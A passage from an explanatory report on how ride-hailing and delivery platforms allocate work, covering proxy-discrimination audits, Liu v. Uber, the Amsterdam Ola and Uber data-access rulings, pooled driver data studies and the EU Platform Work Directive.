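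A formula that applies the same rules to everyone can still disadvantage women by rewarding conduct that is more common among men. For example, a driver may choose to avoid a lucrative district at night because she feels unsafe there, a choice that men may not face. In Europe this could be indirect discrimination, while under American law the question is whether the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

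Some factors may be easier to justify than others. Paying for completed trips has an obvious business purpose, and it also rewards speed. A separate bonus for fast driving would be harder to defend, particularly at a company that also scores drivers on safety. Experience may improve service, but drivers who work fewer hours gain it more slowly.

These findings concern earnings rather than dispatch, but they make a large hidden preference for men unlikely, since it would normally produce a gap that speed, experience and location couldn't explain. However, if researchers measure experience by completed trips, and dispatch offers women fewer trips, the effect of dispatch will look like an effect of experience. Ruling this out would require comparing the offers that men and women received while waiting at the same place and time.

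### How to find a proxy

Location, hours, speed and vehicle can act as proxies for race or gender when a platform uses them in a matching weight or a score. In a segregated city, location can indicate race because drivers often start work near home. Hours can reflect childcare or fear of night work. The Uber study found that men and women drive at different average speeds. An old car, or a bicycle instead of a motorbike, may reflect a low income, which can be related to race.

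These features also have ordinary uses. Platforms need drivers' locations to dispatch them, and a courier on a bicycle can't carry a week's groceries across town. Hannák and colleagues warn that customers' preference for local workers can look like racial bias if most of the town's residents are of one race. Auditors therefore need to know both whether an input carries information about a trait and how the platform's use of it affects each group.

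An auditor can test how much a platform's inputs reveal about gender by training a model to predict gender from them, using workers whose gender is known. The auditor then repeatedly picks a random woman and a random man whom the model hasn't seen, and checks how often it gives the woman the higher probability of being a woman. A result of 50 percent means the inputs carry no usable information about gender, and 100 percent means they reveal it completely. This is a better measure than accuracy, because if 80 percent of drivers are men, a model that always guesses "man" is right 80 percent of the time without using the inputs at all.

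The auditor then reruns the allocation on the platform's records, leaving out one input at a time. A hypothetical ride-hailing platform might get these results:

| Inputs used | Offers per hour to women, for every 100 to men | Average pickup time |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 90 | 5.0 minutes |
| All except share of night work | 97 | 5.0 minutes |
| All except driver's usual speed | 92 | 5.4 minutes |
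| All except age of vehicle | 90 | 5.0 minutes |

Here the share of night work accounts for most of the gap and doesn't make pickups faster. The platform would need another reason to keep it, such as evidence that it prevents assaults. Whether to keep speed is harder to decide, because removing it narrows the gap by only two offers and makes riders wait 24 seconds longer. Vehicle age has no effect on women's offers, but the auditor would have to repeat the test for race.

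Neither step is enough alone. The harm an input does depends on both how well it predicts gender and how much weight the platform gives it, so a weak predictor with a large weight can do more harm than a strong one with almost none. Inputs can also overlap. If home district and vehicle age carry the same information about race, removing only one may leave the gap unchanged, while removing both closes it.

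Rerunning old records can't show how drivers would change their behavior under the new rule, so a platform should confirm the result with a live trial. An audit also requires information about workers' traits. Photo labels may be enough for studying customers' prejudice, but the auditor would have to ask workers about childcare.

### Unequal pay for identical drivers

Income gaps can arise without a score or a proxy. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a ride-hailing market from the drivers' perspective. Drivers who performed identically often earned very different incomes in the simulation, and small changes to its settings could greatly change the distribution of income.

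*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) explains in its summary that the rule of sending the nearest car contributed to inequality, and that the effect depended on where trips began and ended. This rule does not depend on drivers' conduct. A driver who takes a passenger out of the busy area will be far from the next request, while a colleague who stays downtown keeps getting work.

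Luck of this kind can average out. If identical drivers average 20 trips a day and the trips arrive at random, one driver in ten will get about 14 or fewer on a given day, and one in ten will get about 26 or more. Over 20 working days, the middle 80 percent of drivers will be within about 6 percent of the average. A larger gap that lasts for months suggests a more persistent cause, such as where drivers begin their shifts.

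This inequality could also become a racial one if drivers from one racial group mostly live, and so start work, far from the busy districts. The nearest-car rule may then give them less work even if every customer is fair and the platform keeps no scores. Bokányi and Hannák's result does not show that this happens at any real company, but it does mean that researchers who find unequal incomes have to rule out chance and geography before blaming a behavioral score.

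The researchers also tried giving rides first to the drivers who had earned least. This reduced the differences, and it also raised average earnings when trips tended to flow outward. The rule uses a driver's work history, so removing all history from dispatch isn't necessarily the fairest choice.

### Liu v. Uber

American courts have considered biased ratings in a case about removal from the platform. Uber deactivated Thomas Liu, a driver in San Diego, in 2015 when his average rating fell below 4.6 stars. Liu is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent. He sued in October 2020, arguing that passengers were prone to discriminate and that Uber knew it (Eidelson, 2020, *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings*).

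His main claim was disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed four versions of the complaint, although he called the overall theory "certainly plausible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, describes this history in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2023). Chhabria accepted that if Uber deactivated minority drivers disproportionately, the ratings were a likely cause, but he found that the complaint lacked facts suggesting that it did.

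Liu's lawyers tried to supply them with a survey. They emailed about 20,000 Uber drivers, all of them clients of theirs, and about a fifth replied. These shares of respondents said Uber had deactivated them because of their ratings:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| White | 17.4% |
| Black | 24.1% |
| Asian | 24.6% |
| Latinx | 16.9% |
| Other | 24.9% |

An economist calculated that, if race had played no role, such results would arise by chance only once in 10,000 times. In *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit agreed with Chhabria that the survey measured the wrong thing, a flaw that statistical significance can't fix. The lawyers had asked whether low ratings were the reason for a driver's deactivation, if there had been one, which left out drivers who were still working.

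The court borrowed Chhabria's example of 100 white and 100 Black drivers, in which Uber deactivates 20 of the white drivers and 10 of the Black drivers, five in each group because of ratings. Both groups have a 5 percent risk of being deactivated over ratings. But half of the deactivated Black drivers would answer yes, compared with a quarter of the deactivated white drivers, so the survey would show a disparity even though the risk is the same.

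The survey's second flaw partly offsets the first. Among drivers who had answered no and replied to a follow-up, 51.7 percent said Uber had never deactivated them. The court reasonably saw this as proof that the question had confused people, but it also means the sample wasn't limited to deactivated drivers. If every driver had replied, the share answering yes would have been the right figure. But drivers with working accounts had little reason to answer such a question, and nobody knows how many ignored it or whether that number differed by race. The survey is a reason to examine Uber's records, but it can't replace them.

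Liu had also described riders who canceled after seeing his picture. The court replied that people who never took the ride couldn't have rated him. That is true, and the lawsuit was about his ratings, but in a market like the one Xu and Xu model, such cancellations could still reduce the work a driver gets.

The EEOC supported Liu because it thought the courts were asking for evidence too early. Uber holds the figures on deactivations, and plaintiffs normally get such figures only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The agency argued that a plaintiff without them could cite real-world conditions instead. In an Arkansas case, for instance, an appeals court let a plaintiff challenge a ban on hiring people with felony convictions by citing the state's higher incarceration rate for Black people, without figures from the employer.

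The Ninth Circuit assumed that this route could work in an appropriate case, but found that the research Liu cited had too little data on actual conditions to suggest a significant disparity at Uber. The comparison with Arkansas is limited because a conviction leads directly to exclusion under a hiring ban, while a racial gap in ratings leads to deactivations only if it pushes enough drivers below the cutoff, as the two cutoffs in the earlier example show. Only Uber knew how many drivers were close to 4.6 stars. The findings Botelho and colleagues published a year later would have given Liu better data on customers, but not on Uber.

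The claim of intentional discrimination failed too. Liu pointed out that Uber had once refused to allow tipping in its app, citing concern about riders' bias. The court held that knowing about a policy's harmful effects isn't the same as intending them.

The court upheld the dismissal on June 24, 2024, in a decision that doesn't set a precedent. The EEOC backed Liu's request for a rehearing and objected that the judges had demanded "data" on "actual conditions" from someone who had no access to it (EEOC, 2024). The full court refused on August 6 (Berg, *9th Circ. Won't Rehear Ex-Uber Driver's Race Bias Suit*, 2024), and none of its judges had asked for a vote (Law360, *9th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc After Race Bias Ruling For Uber*, 2024). Liu lost without any court examining how often Uber deactivated drivers of each race over their ratings.

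## How access rights and pooled data reveal a score

Thomas Liu lost in part because only Uber had the figures he needed. Drivers in the EU and the UK can demand their own records through an access request, and in 2020 a group of UK drivers and one from Portugal sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam to enforce that right. Ola is a ride-hailing company whose parent is in Bangalore, and both companies had Dutch subsidiaries. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, along with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps gig workers obtain their data.

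Two of the three cases, one against Ola and one against Uber, concerned access to data, including data on how software allocated rides. The third was about dismissal, because Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts and accused the drivers of fraud. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the drivers in the access cases wanted to prove that they had an employment relationship with the companies. Evidence that software supervised them would help.

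### Two scores at Ola and a profile at Uber

Ola's "fraud probability score" was a risk profile that used personal data to predict a driver's behavior and reliability, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Ola could use such a score to decide whom to investigate or to give drivers with high scores lower priority for rides. An honest driver with an unusual pattern of trips would probably notice being investigated but not being given lower priority.

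LatestLaws reports that Ola also had an "earning profile", which influenced work allocation. The name suggests that Ola calculated it from past earnings, which would make it a behavioral score. The name doesn't indicate whether Ola sent more rides to drivers who had earned a lot or to those who had earned little.

Uber kept a profile of each driver with staff notes, reports, and tags, which are short labels such as "inappropriate behaviour". The tags would matter to allocation only if Uber used them in dispatch as well as to help customer service staff answer complaints. Uber's dispatch relied on batched matching, as at Lyft, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. To find out whether the matching system used the tags, the drivers needed both the tags and a list of the system's inputs.

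### The 2021 rulings

The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases in March 2021. Ola had to give the drivers the personal data behind both scores and behind Guardian, its system for detecting irregularities, along with anonymized ratings. The court refused the drivers' request for their histories of accepted and canceled bookings, because they hadn't made clear that they couldn't see those histories in Ola's app.

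Drivers can have the data behind a score without knowing its logic. If Ola had disclosed that it counted four cancellations in a driver's fraud score, the driver could have corrected a wrong count but wouldn't have known whether four was a lot or whether they had lost any rides because of it. The court accepted that the earning profile, the detection of irregularities and the assignment of trips had some effect on drivers' behavior. But it refused to order an explanation of these systems because the drivers hadn't proved that the systems affected them significantly enough.

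The court ordered Ola to explain its automatic fines for rides that the company considered invalid, because the fines took money that drivers were owed under their contracts. Ola had to give the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had recognized a right to such an explanation before.

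In the access case against Uber, the court ordered the company to give the drivers anonymized individual ratings within two months. According to DPTribune, the court refused access to the notes, tags and reports. It found some of the drivers' requests too general or insufficiently explained, and weighed others against passengers' privacy. It also declined to order Uber to explain ride matching, because the drivers hadn't adequately explained why its effect on them was significant.

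The dismissal case depended on whether humans had made the decisions. Uber said that a risk team decided whether to close an account after software had signaled possible fraud. The drivers didn't contest this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. Two of the drivers still obtained the data that had led to their exclusion, according to Pitane Blue. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) covers a separate dismissal case, which was not about how Uber allocated rides.

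### The 2023 appeals

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of this. The table shows what the companies had to disclose after each round:

| Subject | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ola's fraud probability score and earning profile | Data | Data and explanation |
| Ola's ride allocation | No explanation | Explanation |
| Uber's ride matching and pricing | No explanation | Explanation |
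| Uber's dismissals | Data for two drivers | Data and explanation for three of four drivers |

It is unclear whether the drivers also won access to every note and tag. The appeal court held in general terms that Uber had wrongly rejected their requests for information, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty.

The court also decided that PDF files don't satisfy the right to receive data in a machine-readable form. This matters to researchers because it is difficult to combine the records of hundreds of drivers from PDFs.

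### When a ride is significant

The appeal court looked at decisions about drivers together, although the best argument against treating each match as a significant decision is that missing one £10 ride does a driver little harm. In a passage on Uber's pricing that the AI Incident Database quotes, the court described "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine what drivers can earn. It also counted ride assignment and driver ratings as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

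The income a driver could lose is a reason to use this approach. If a score takes away one ride in 25 from a driver who would otherwise complete 100 rides a week at £10 each, the driver loses £40 a week, or about £1,900 over 48 weeks. Even if other rides made up for half of that, most drivers would care about the rest.

The ruling entitled the drivers to find out how the software worked, but the court's conclusion isn't evidence that Ola's or Uber's software treated them badly. Ride allocation affects drivers' income in any system, including one that always sends the nearest car.

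### Human involvement and who must prove it

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three appeals, explains that under European guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. This test is hard to meet for dispatch because nobody can review each match in the seconds before a driver gets an offer, so the dispute was about dismissals.

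This time Uber's account of its Kraków-based risk team did not persuade the court. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that Uber's privacy statement said the company made automated decisions when it deactivated users for fraud. Uber's messages to the drivers mentioned no specific conduct. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver to talk before deciding whether to close the account. It concluded that Uber hadn't shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator ends its summary of the case by reporting meaningful human intervention in every dismissal, which contradicts both Biber and the rest of the summary.

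In Dutch law, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, include the question of whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof. If it did, it had good reason, because the drivers could not know who in Kraków had opened their files or for how long, while Uber could have produced its records.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the same issue. It had worked with its French counterpart, which had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or ratings that were too low (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Uber said that it would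 appeal and that its policies include human reviews. The fine concerns deactivations, so it is not evidence that low ratings also reduced the number of offers a driver received.

In the 2023 appeals, the court ruled against the drivers on one point, holding that companies have to explain the logic of a decision only if it is fully automated. Metikoš thinks the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading and points to a 2020 ruling in which the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a platform that puts a competent person in charge of dismissals no longer has to explain the software that advises that person. The Platform Work Directive closes much of this gap.

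### Trade secrets and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Uber and Ola argued that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request if refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The appeal court found that withholding everything was neither, because they could disclose part of the information. According to Metikoš, the companies had to give the factors in a decision and their weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for it.

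A courier who knew the weights in Glovo's Florence formula, from the Italian inspections, could see which habits mattered most. To calculate their own score, they would also need to know how the rest of the fleet had done.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice required a more individual explanation in the credit case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data in that check. Disclosing the algorithm or describing every step is not enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either.

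A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. The disclosure requirement goes further than the Amsterdam rulings because it lets an independent body check whether the secret exists and whether the explanation matches the system.

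The ruling concerned credit, but it interprets the same article that the drivers relied on. Ride allocation is more complicated because the result also depends on other drivers. In the earlier example with a single job, the platform predicted a 60 percent chance that courier A would accept and a 90 percent chance for courier B. It may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, so the platform could tell A that they would have received the offer with a prediction above 90 percent, without revealing who B was.

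Such an explanation covers only one job. A driver who wants to know what a tag has cost them over a year would need the platform to rerun thousands of matches without the tag. It is unclear whether an access request entitles anyone to that.

### What the drivers received

In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to carry out the appeal court's order on dismissals, according to an update in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties of €584,000 concerned dismissed drivers, so they don't show how much Uber disclosed about ride allocation.

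Asking for data could also be difficult. In December 2023, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), decided that Uber had made its digital form for access requests too hard for drivers to reach.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) has the best description of how Uber answers drivers' requests for their data. The Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years. A driver typically received 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them data tables from different parts of Uber's systems. The files covered trips and payments in detail but had no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match the two by time. In February 2022, the column for the passenger's fare apparently began to contain something else, and the researchers lost a year of data on Uber's share of fares.

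A driver could see from these files when they had worked, which trips they had made and what Uber had paid them. To reconstruct a single match, they would need the matching weight of every available driver for every open request at that moment. The right of access covers only a person's own data, so even a complete response would include that driver's weights but not those of competing drivers.

### What 258 drivers' records showed

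Pooling the records of many drivers can reveal patterns that a single driver would miss. Binns and colleagues analyzed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 UK drivers made between 2016 and 2024, using data that Uber sent in response to access requests. They chose what to measure after a session with 15 drivers. One driver described rejecting two jobs, getting no more offers and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?"

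The researchers compared the periods before and after dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Until then, Uber had based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed percentage. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently.

The results depend on what counts as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time spent waiting for requests, and the UK Supreme Court agreed. These were the average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance:

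| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| With waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |

Hourly pay fell by 3 percent excluding waiting time and by 14 percent counting it. Dividing the second row by the first gives the approximate share of time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60 to 53 percent. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, the drop in hourly pay, counting waiting time, would have been about four fifths smaller. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than driving passengers.

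Drivers can wait longer for jobs even if Uber hasn't changed how it ranks them. If the number of rides stays the same and drivers spend 13 percent more hours online, the share of their time spent on jobs falls from 60 to 53 percent. Drivers at the session blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the workforce.

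They also found that Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, which supports the company's statement that it had been stable for years. But the median rose to 29 percent. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Its share was larger on more expensive trips. After drivers' pay but before other costs, Uber's income per hour of driving rose from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began.

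*FairFare* (2025), a similar American project, pooled data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers to measure how rideshare companies divide fares. On average, passengers paid $24.71 and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Pooled records are much better for measuring this split than for determining which driver gets a ride.

### Winners and losers

To study inequality, Binns and colleagues selected the 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. Their average hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. These figures are probably not adjusted for inflation, since the researchers describe the drop as larger than the one across all drivers. Ninety-three of the 114 earned less per hour than before, and 21 earned more.

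If pay had only fluctuated at random, about half the drivers would have lost pay. A split of 93 to 21 is strong evidence that conditions got worse for most drivers in the group.

The evidence that dynamic pricing increased inequality is weaker. The researchers compared the 21 drivers whose pay rose after the change with the 93 whose pay fell. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, then diverged, and converged somewhat toward the end of 2024. But groups sorted this way will diverge even if the gains and losses are due to luck. A better test would be to compare the spread of all 114 drivers' pay before and after the change, or to check whether the drivers who gained in the first six months were still ahead in the next six.

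The winners had somewhat higher acceptance rates, though they worked similar hours and were no more experienced. Uber's dispatch system may have favored drivers who accepted more. But drivers who accept more would spend less time waiting under any system, and the winners may have accepted more because they got better offers. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the differences were small.

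Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' knowledge of what a trip pays had become useless. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in a later year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023.

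The other results don't fit the complete break that this suggests. A model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024, well after dynamic pricing began, although the researchers describe older data as consistently poor at predicting the new prices. A value as extreme as −54 could come from a variable that changed its meaning, as the fare column did in 2022. Drivers may well have found their pay harder to predict, but the models are weak evidence for it.

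The sample also may not represent the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, because those who sign up with a campaign group are more likely to have had trouble with the company. The drivers in the study had a similar gender mix to British private-hire drivers but were slightly younger.

### What pooled records leave out

The records don't include offers that went to drivers outside the pool, which holds 258 of 100,000 drivers. If drivers had joined at random and one of them competed with ten other drivers for a ride, the chance that any of the ten was also in the pool would be about 1 in 40, so researchers could almost never compare the driver who got a ride with those who didn't.

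A larger pool would help, but it wouldn't contain the weights unless Uber included them in its answers. Suppose two drivers in the pool are waiting on the same street and the one slightly farther from the passenger gets the ride. Uber may have predicted that this driver was more likely to accept, or that the other would suit a second passenger better. Or one of them may have had a weak GPS signal. The trip records look the same in each case, so researchers can't use them to tell why Uber chose that driver.

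Pooled records are better suited to testing for an average effect. If the files record the time of each refusal, researchers could compare drivers' waits for the next offer after a refusal with waits that began at the same hour in the same area after a completed trip. A consistent difference of several minutes would support the suspicion of the driver who felt ignored, but wouldn't prove it, since drivers may refuse more often when the available rides are poor or demand is falling.

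Regulators and courts can avoid these limits because they can demand a company's internal records. The inspectors who examined Glovo, for example, didn't have to infer its weights from couriers' hours. But workers can make access requests without waiting for an authority to act, and an inspector can use an odd pattern in pooled data to decide which records to ask for.

### The claim over Uber's pay and ride allocation

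Worker Info Exchange has since moved from requesting data to challenging how Uber sets pay. In November 2025 it sent Uber a formal letter demanding that the company stop using AI to set pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). Litigation Finance Insider reported that Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, agreed to pay for the case. By early September 2026, the group had filed a collective claim at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of about 241,000 drivers.

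WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract from a summons, sets out a collective claim covering anyone who has driven for Uber since December 1, 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The foundation that brought the claim argues that Uber breaks Article 22 of the GDPR by letting software decide, without human involvement, what drivers earn and who gets each ride. It also accuses Uber of training its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis and of sending their data to the United States without safeguards for more than two years.

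Drivers in the earlier cases had to show that ride allocation was an automated decision before they could get an explanation of it. The foundation claims that the decisions themselves are illegal. If Uber can prove that it needs automated allocation to perform its contracts with drivers, Article 22 may allow it with the required safeguards, as the Italian data protection authority accepted in Glovo's case.

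The economics consultancy Oxera used trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests to make a preliminary estimate of the damages. It concluded that 48 percent of the drivers in its Dutch data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK, 66.7 percent lost an average of £5,337.

These averages appear to cover only the drivers who lost income. In the Dutch data, a slight majority did not, and if they gained about €6,900 a year on average, the drivers as a group would have lost nothing. A court can still award damages to those who lost. But incomes rise and fall every year, so the 48 percent who lost income mean little without an estimate of how many drivers would have earned less anyway. Oxera's estimates also combine the effects of pay and ride allocation, so they don't show what drivers lost because someone else got the ride.

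Uber rejects the allegations. According to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, the company said it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behavior or use a history of accepting or refusing trips to personalize pay. Uber says dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips, and that drivers see their earnings and the destination before they accept. Some drivers report that Uber has shown two people different pay for the same trip. Uber's denial could still be true if the offers came at different moments, because prices change quickly.

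The Oxford data fit Uber's denial reasonably well. Using variables such as distance, duration and time of day, the models explained 86 percent of the variation in pay within 2022 and within 2023, and 89 percent within 2024. If Uber had begun to set pay largely by each driver's past behavior, those variables should have explained less than before. But small personal adjustments would hardly affect the result, and some of the models' more than 60 variables may have differed between drivers.

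Uber's detailed denial addresses pay but not who receives an offer. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behavior. A company can target trips this way while offering every driver the same price for the same trip. Uber already gives American drivers in its higher tiers a larger share of exclusive requests, and in many places a driver's acceptance rate helps determine their tier.

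No ruling on the claim is known as of early December 2026. The court first has to decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers. If the case goes ahead, the judges could ask for Uber's dispatch records, including the weights assigned to drivers who didn't get a ride.

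## Rules and redesigns meant to correct allocation

The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets conditions that a system must meet while it is running, whereas the claim against Uber concerns whether its past allocation was legal. The directive also settles a question that divided the Amsterdam courts, which was whether allocation affects drivers significantly enough to count as automated decision-making. Its definition of an automated decision-making system explicitly includes decisions about access to work assignments, so it covers both dispatch and slot booking.

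### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Platforms also may not collect data about people who are neither working nor offering to work, which would rule out Glovo's off-shift location tracking. They may not process data to infer traits such as health or religion, or to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, for instance by joining a strike.

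The words "to infer" and "to predict" are open to dispute. Suppose a platform trains a model to predict missed sessions, and some couriers' past absences fell on strike days. The model could lower those couriers' chances of getting work although nobody set out to predict strikes, and the platform would say it was predicting attendance. Discrimination law, which covers effects, would probably be a better basis for a challenge.

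### What platforms must disclose

Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers in writing which kinds of decisions their systems make or support, which data and main parameters the systems use, and how much each parameter matters. They must also explain how a worker's behavior influences the decisions. Workers get a concise version by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version at any time.

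These duties apply to any system that functions as a behavioral score, whatever the company calls it. A company would therefore have to include a predicted chance of acceptance on the list if it is a main parameter in dispatch, but could omit it if it is a minor one.

The disclosure may still be too general to use. The directive requires the "relative importance" of the parameters but doesn't specify percentages, so a platform might only list them in order. These two formulas would produce the same list:

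| | Contribution | Customer rating | High-demand slots | No-show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glovo's weights in Florence | 45% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Invented weights | 30% | 28% | 27% | 15% |

On Glovo's five-point scale, a courier who never works at weekend dinnertime loses 0.85 points under the first formula and 1.35 under the second. A courier who keeps the Sabbath couldn't tell from the list how much missing those hours would lower their score.

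Workers can also take their ratings and reviews with them or have the platform send them directly to someone else. This could make pooling data easier, because researchers would no longer depend on each driver forwarding dozens of files.

### Human evaluation and review

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems and to evaluate the effect of individual decisions at least every two years. These people must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

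The evaluation has to cover equal treatment, but Article 7 forbids platforms from inferring who belongs to many of the groups they would have to compare. A voluntary survey run by an independent body seems the safest solution. If couriers average 24 hours a week with a standard deviation of 12, the survey would need about 400 couriers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent gap in hours, and few cities have that many couriers with a disability who would answer.

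Only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make an equally harmful decision. An ordinary drop in a ranking is probably not harmful enough to require a human decision. But the courier who testified in Bologna estimated that couriers in Deliveroo's lowest group could book only one or two hours a week, which is close to a suspension.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. They can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These rights work well when a platform closes an account but badly for dispatch, because a courier who never received an offer doesn't know there was a decision to ask about.

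Unions and other organizations can bring cases on workers' behalf, as far as national law allows. Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which duties cover self-employed workers

The directive's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, explain that automated systems affect the data and earning opportunities of self-employed people much as they affect those of employees. The rules on data and review therefore apply to both, while those on health, safety and consultation protect only employees:

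| Duty | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of parameters (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
| Human evaluation (Article 10) | Yes, and their representatives take part | Yes, but their representatives can only demand the results |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, unless they are "business users" |
| No undue pressure from automated systems (Article 12) | Yes | No |
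| Consultation before major changes (Article 13) | Yes | No |

A separate EU regulation from 2019 gives rights to transparency and complaints to business users, who are people offering goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A freelancer who finds clients on a marketplace is more likely to be a business user than a courier to whom a delivery company assigns orders.

Workers can also gain the stronger rights by being classified as employees. The directive presumes that they are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. A behavioral score can be part of the evidence of direction and control.

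### After the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a draft law, including Germany and Denmark. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

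Italian law now provides a basis for the directive's rights for a courier in Milan. A courier in Berlin generally can't enforce those rights against a private platform, because a directive binds governments, not companies. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the courier might be able to claim damages from the state. In the meantime, the GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

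The European Commission can start proceedings against governments that are late in implementing a directive by sending a letter of formal notice, but only the EU Court of Justice can rule that they have broken EU law. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines put pressure on governments, but couriers receive nothing from them.

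National laws may also miss part of the problem when couriers work for subcontractors, as many do in German food delivery. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labor in the industry. The directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection, but a courier may still struggle to find out whether the subcontractor or the platform's software withheld a shift.

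### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change two GDPR rules. Companies could resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. They could also more easily claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract, because the fact that a human could have made it would no longer be enough to refute that claim.

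A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied these changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, the researchers concluded that drivers would have found it harder to get their data and that Uber would have had a stronger position on the accounts it closed. This legal thought experiment doesn't show how judges would rule.

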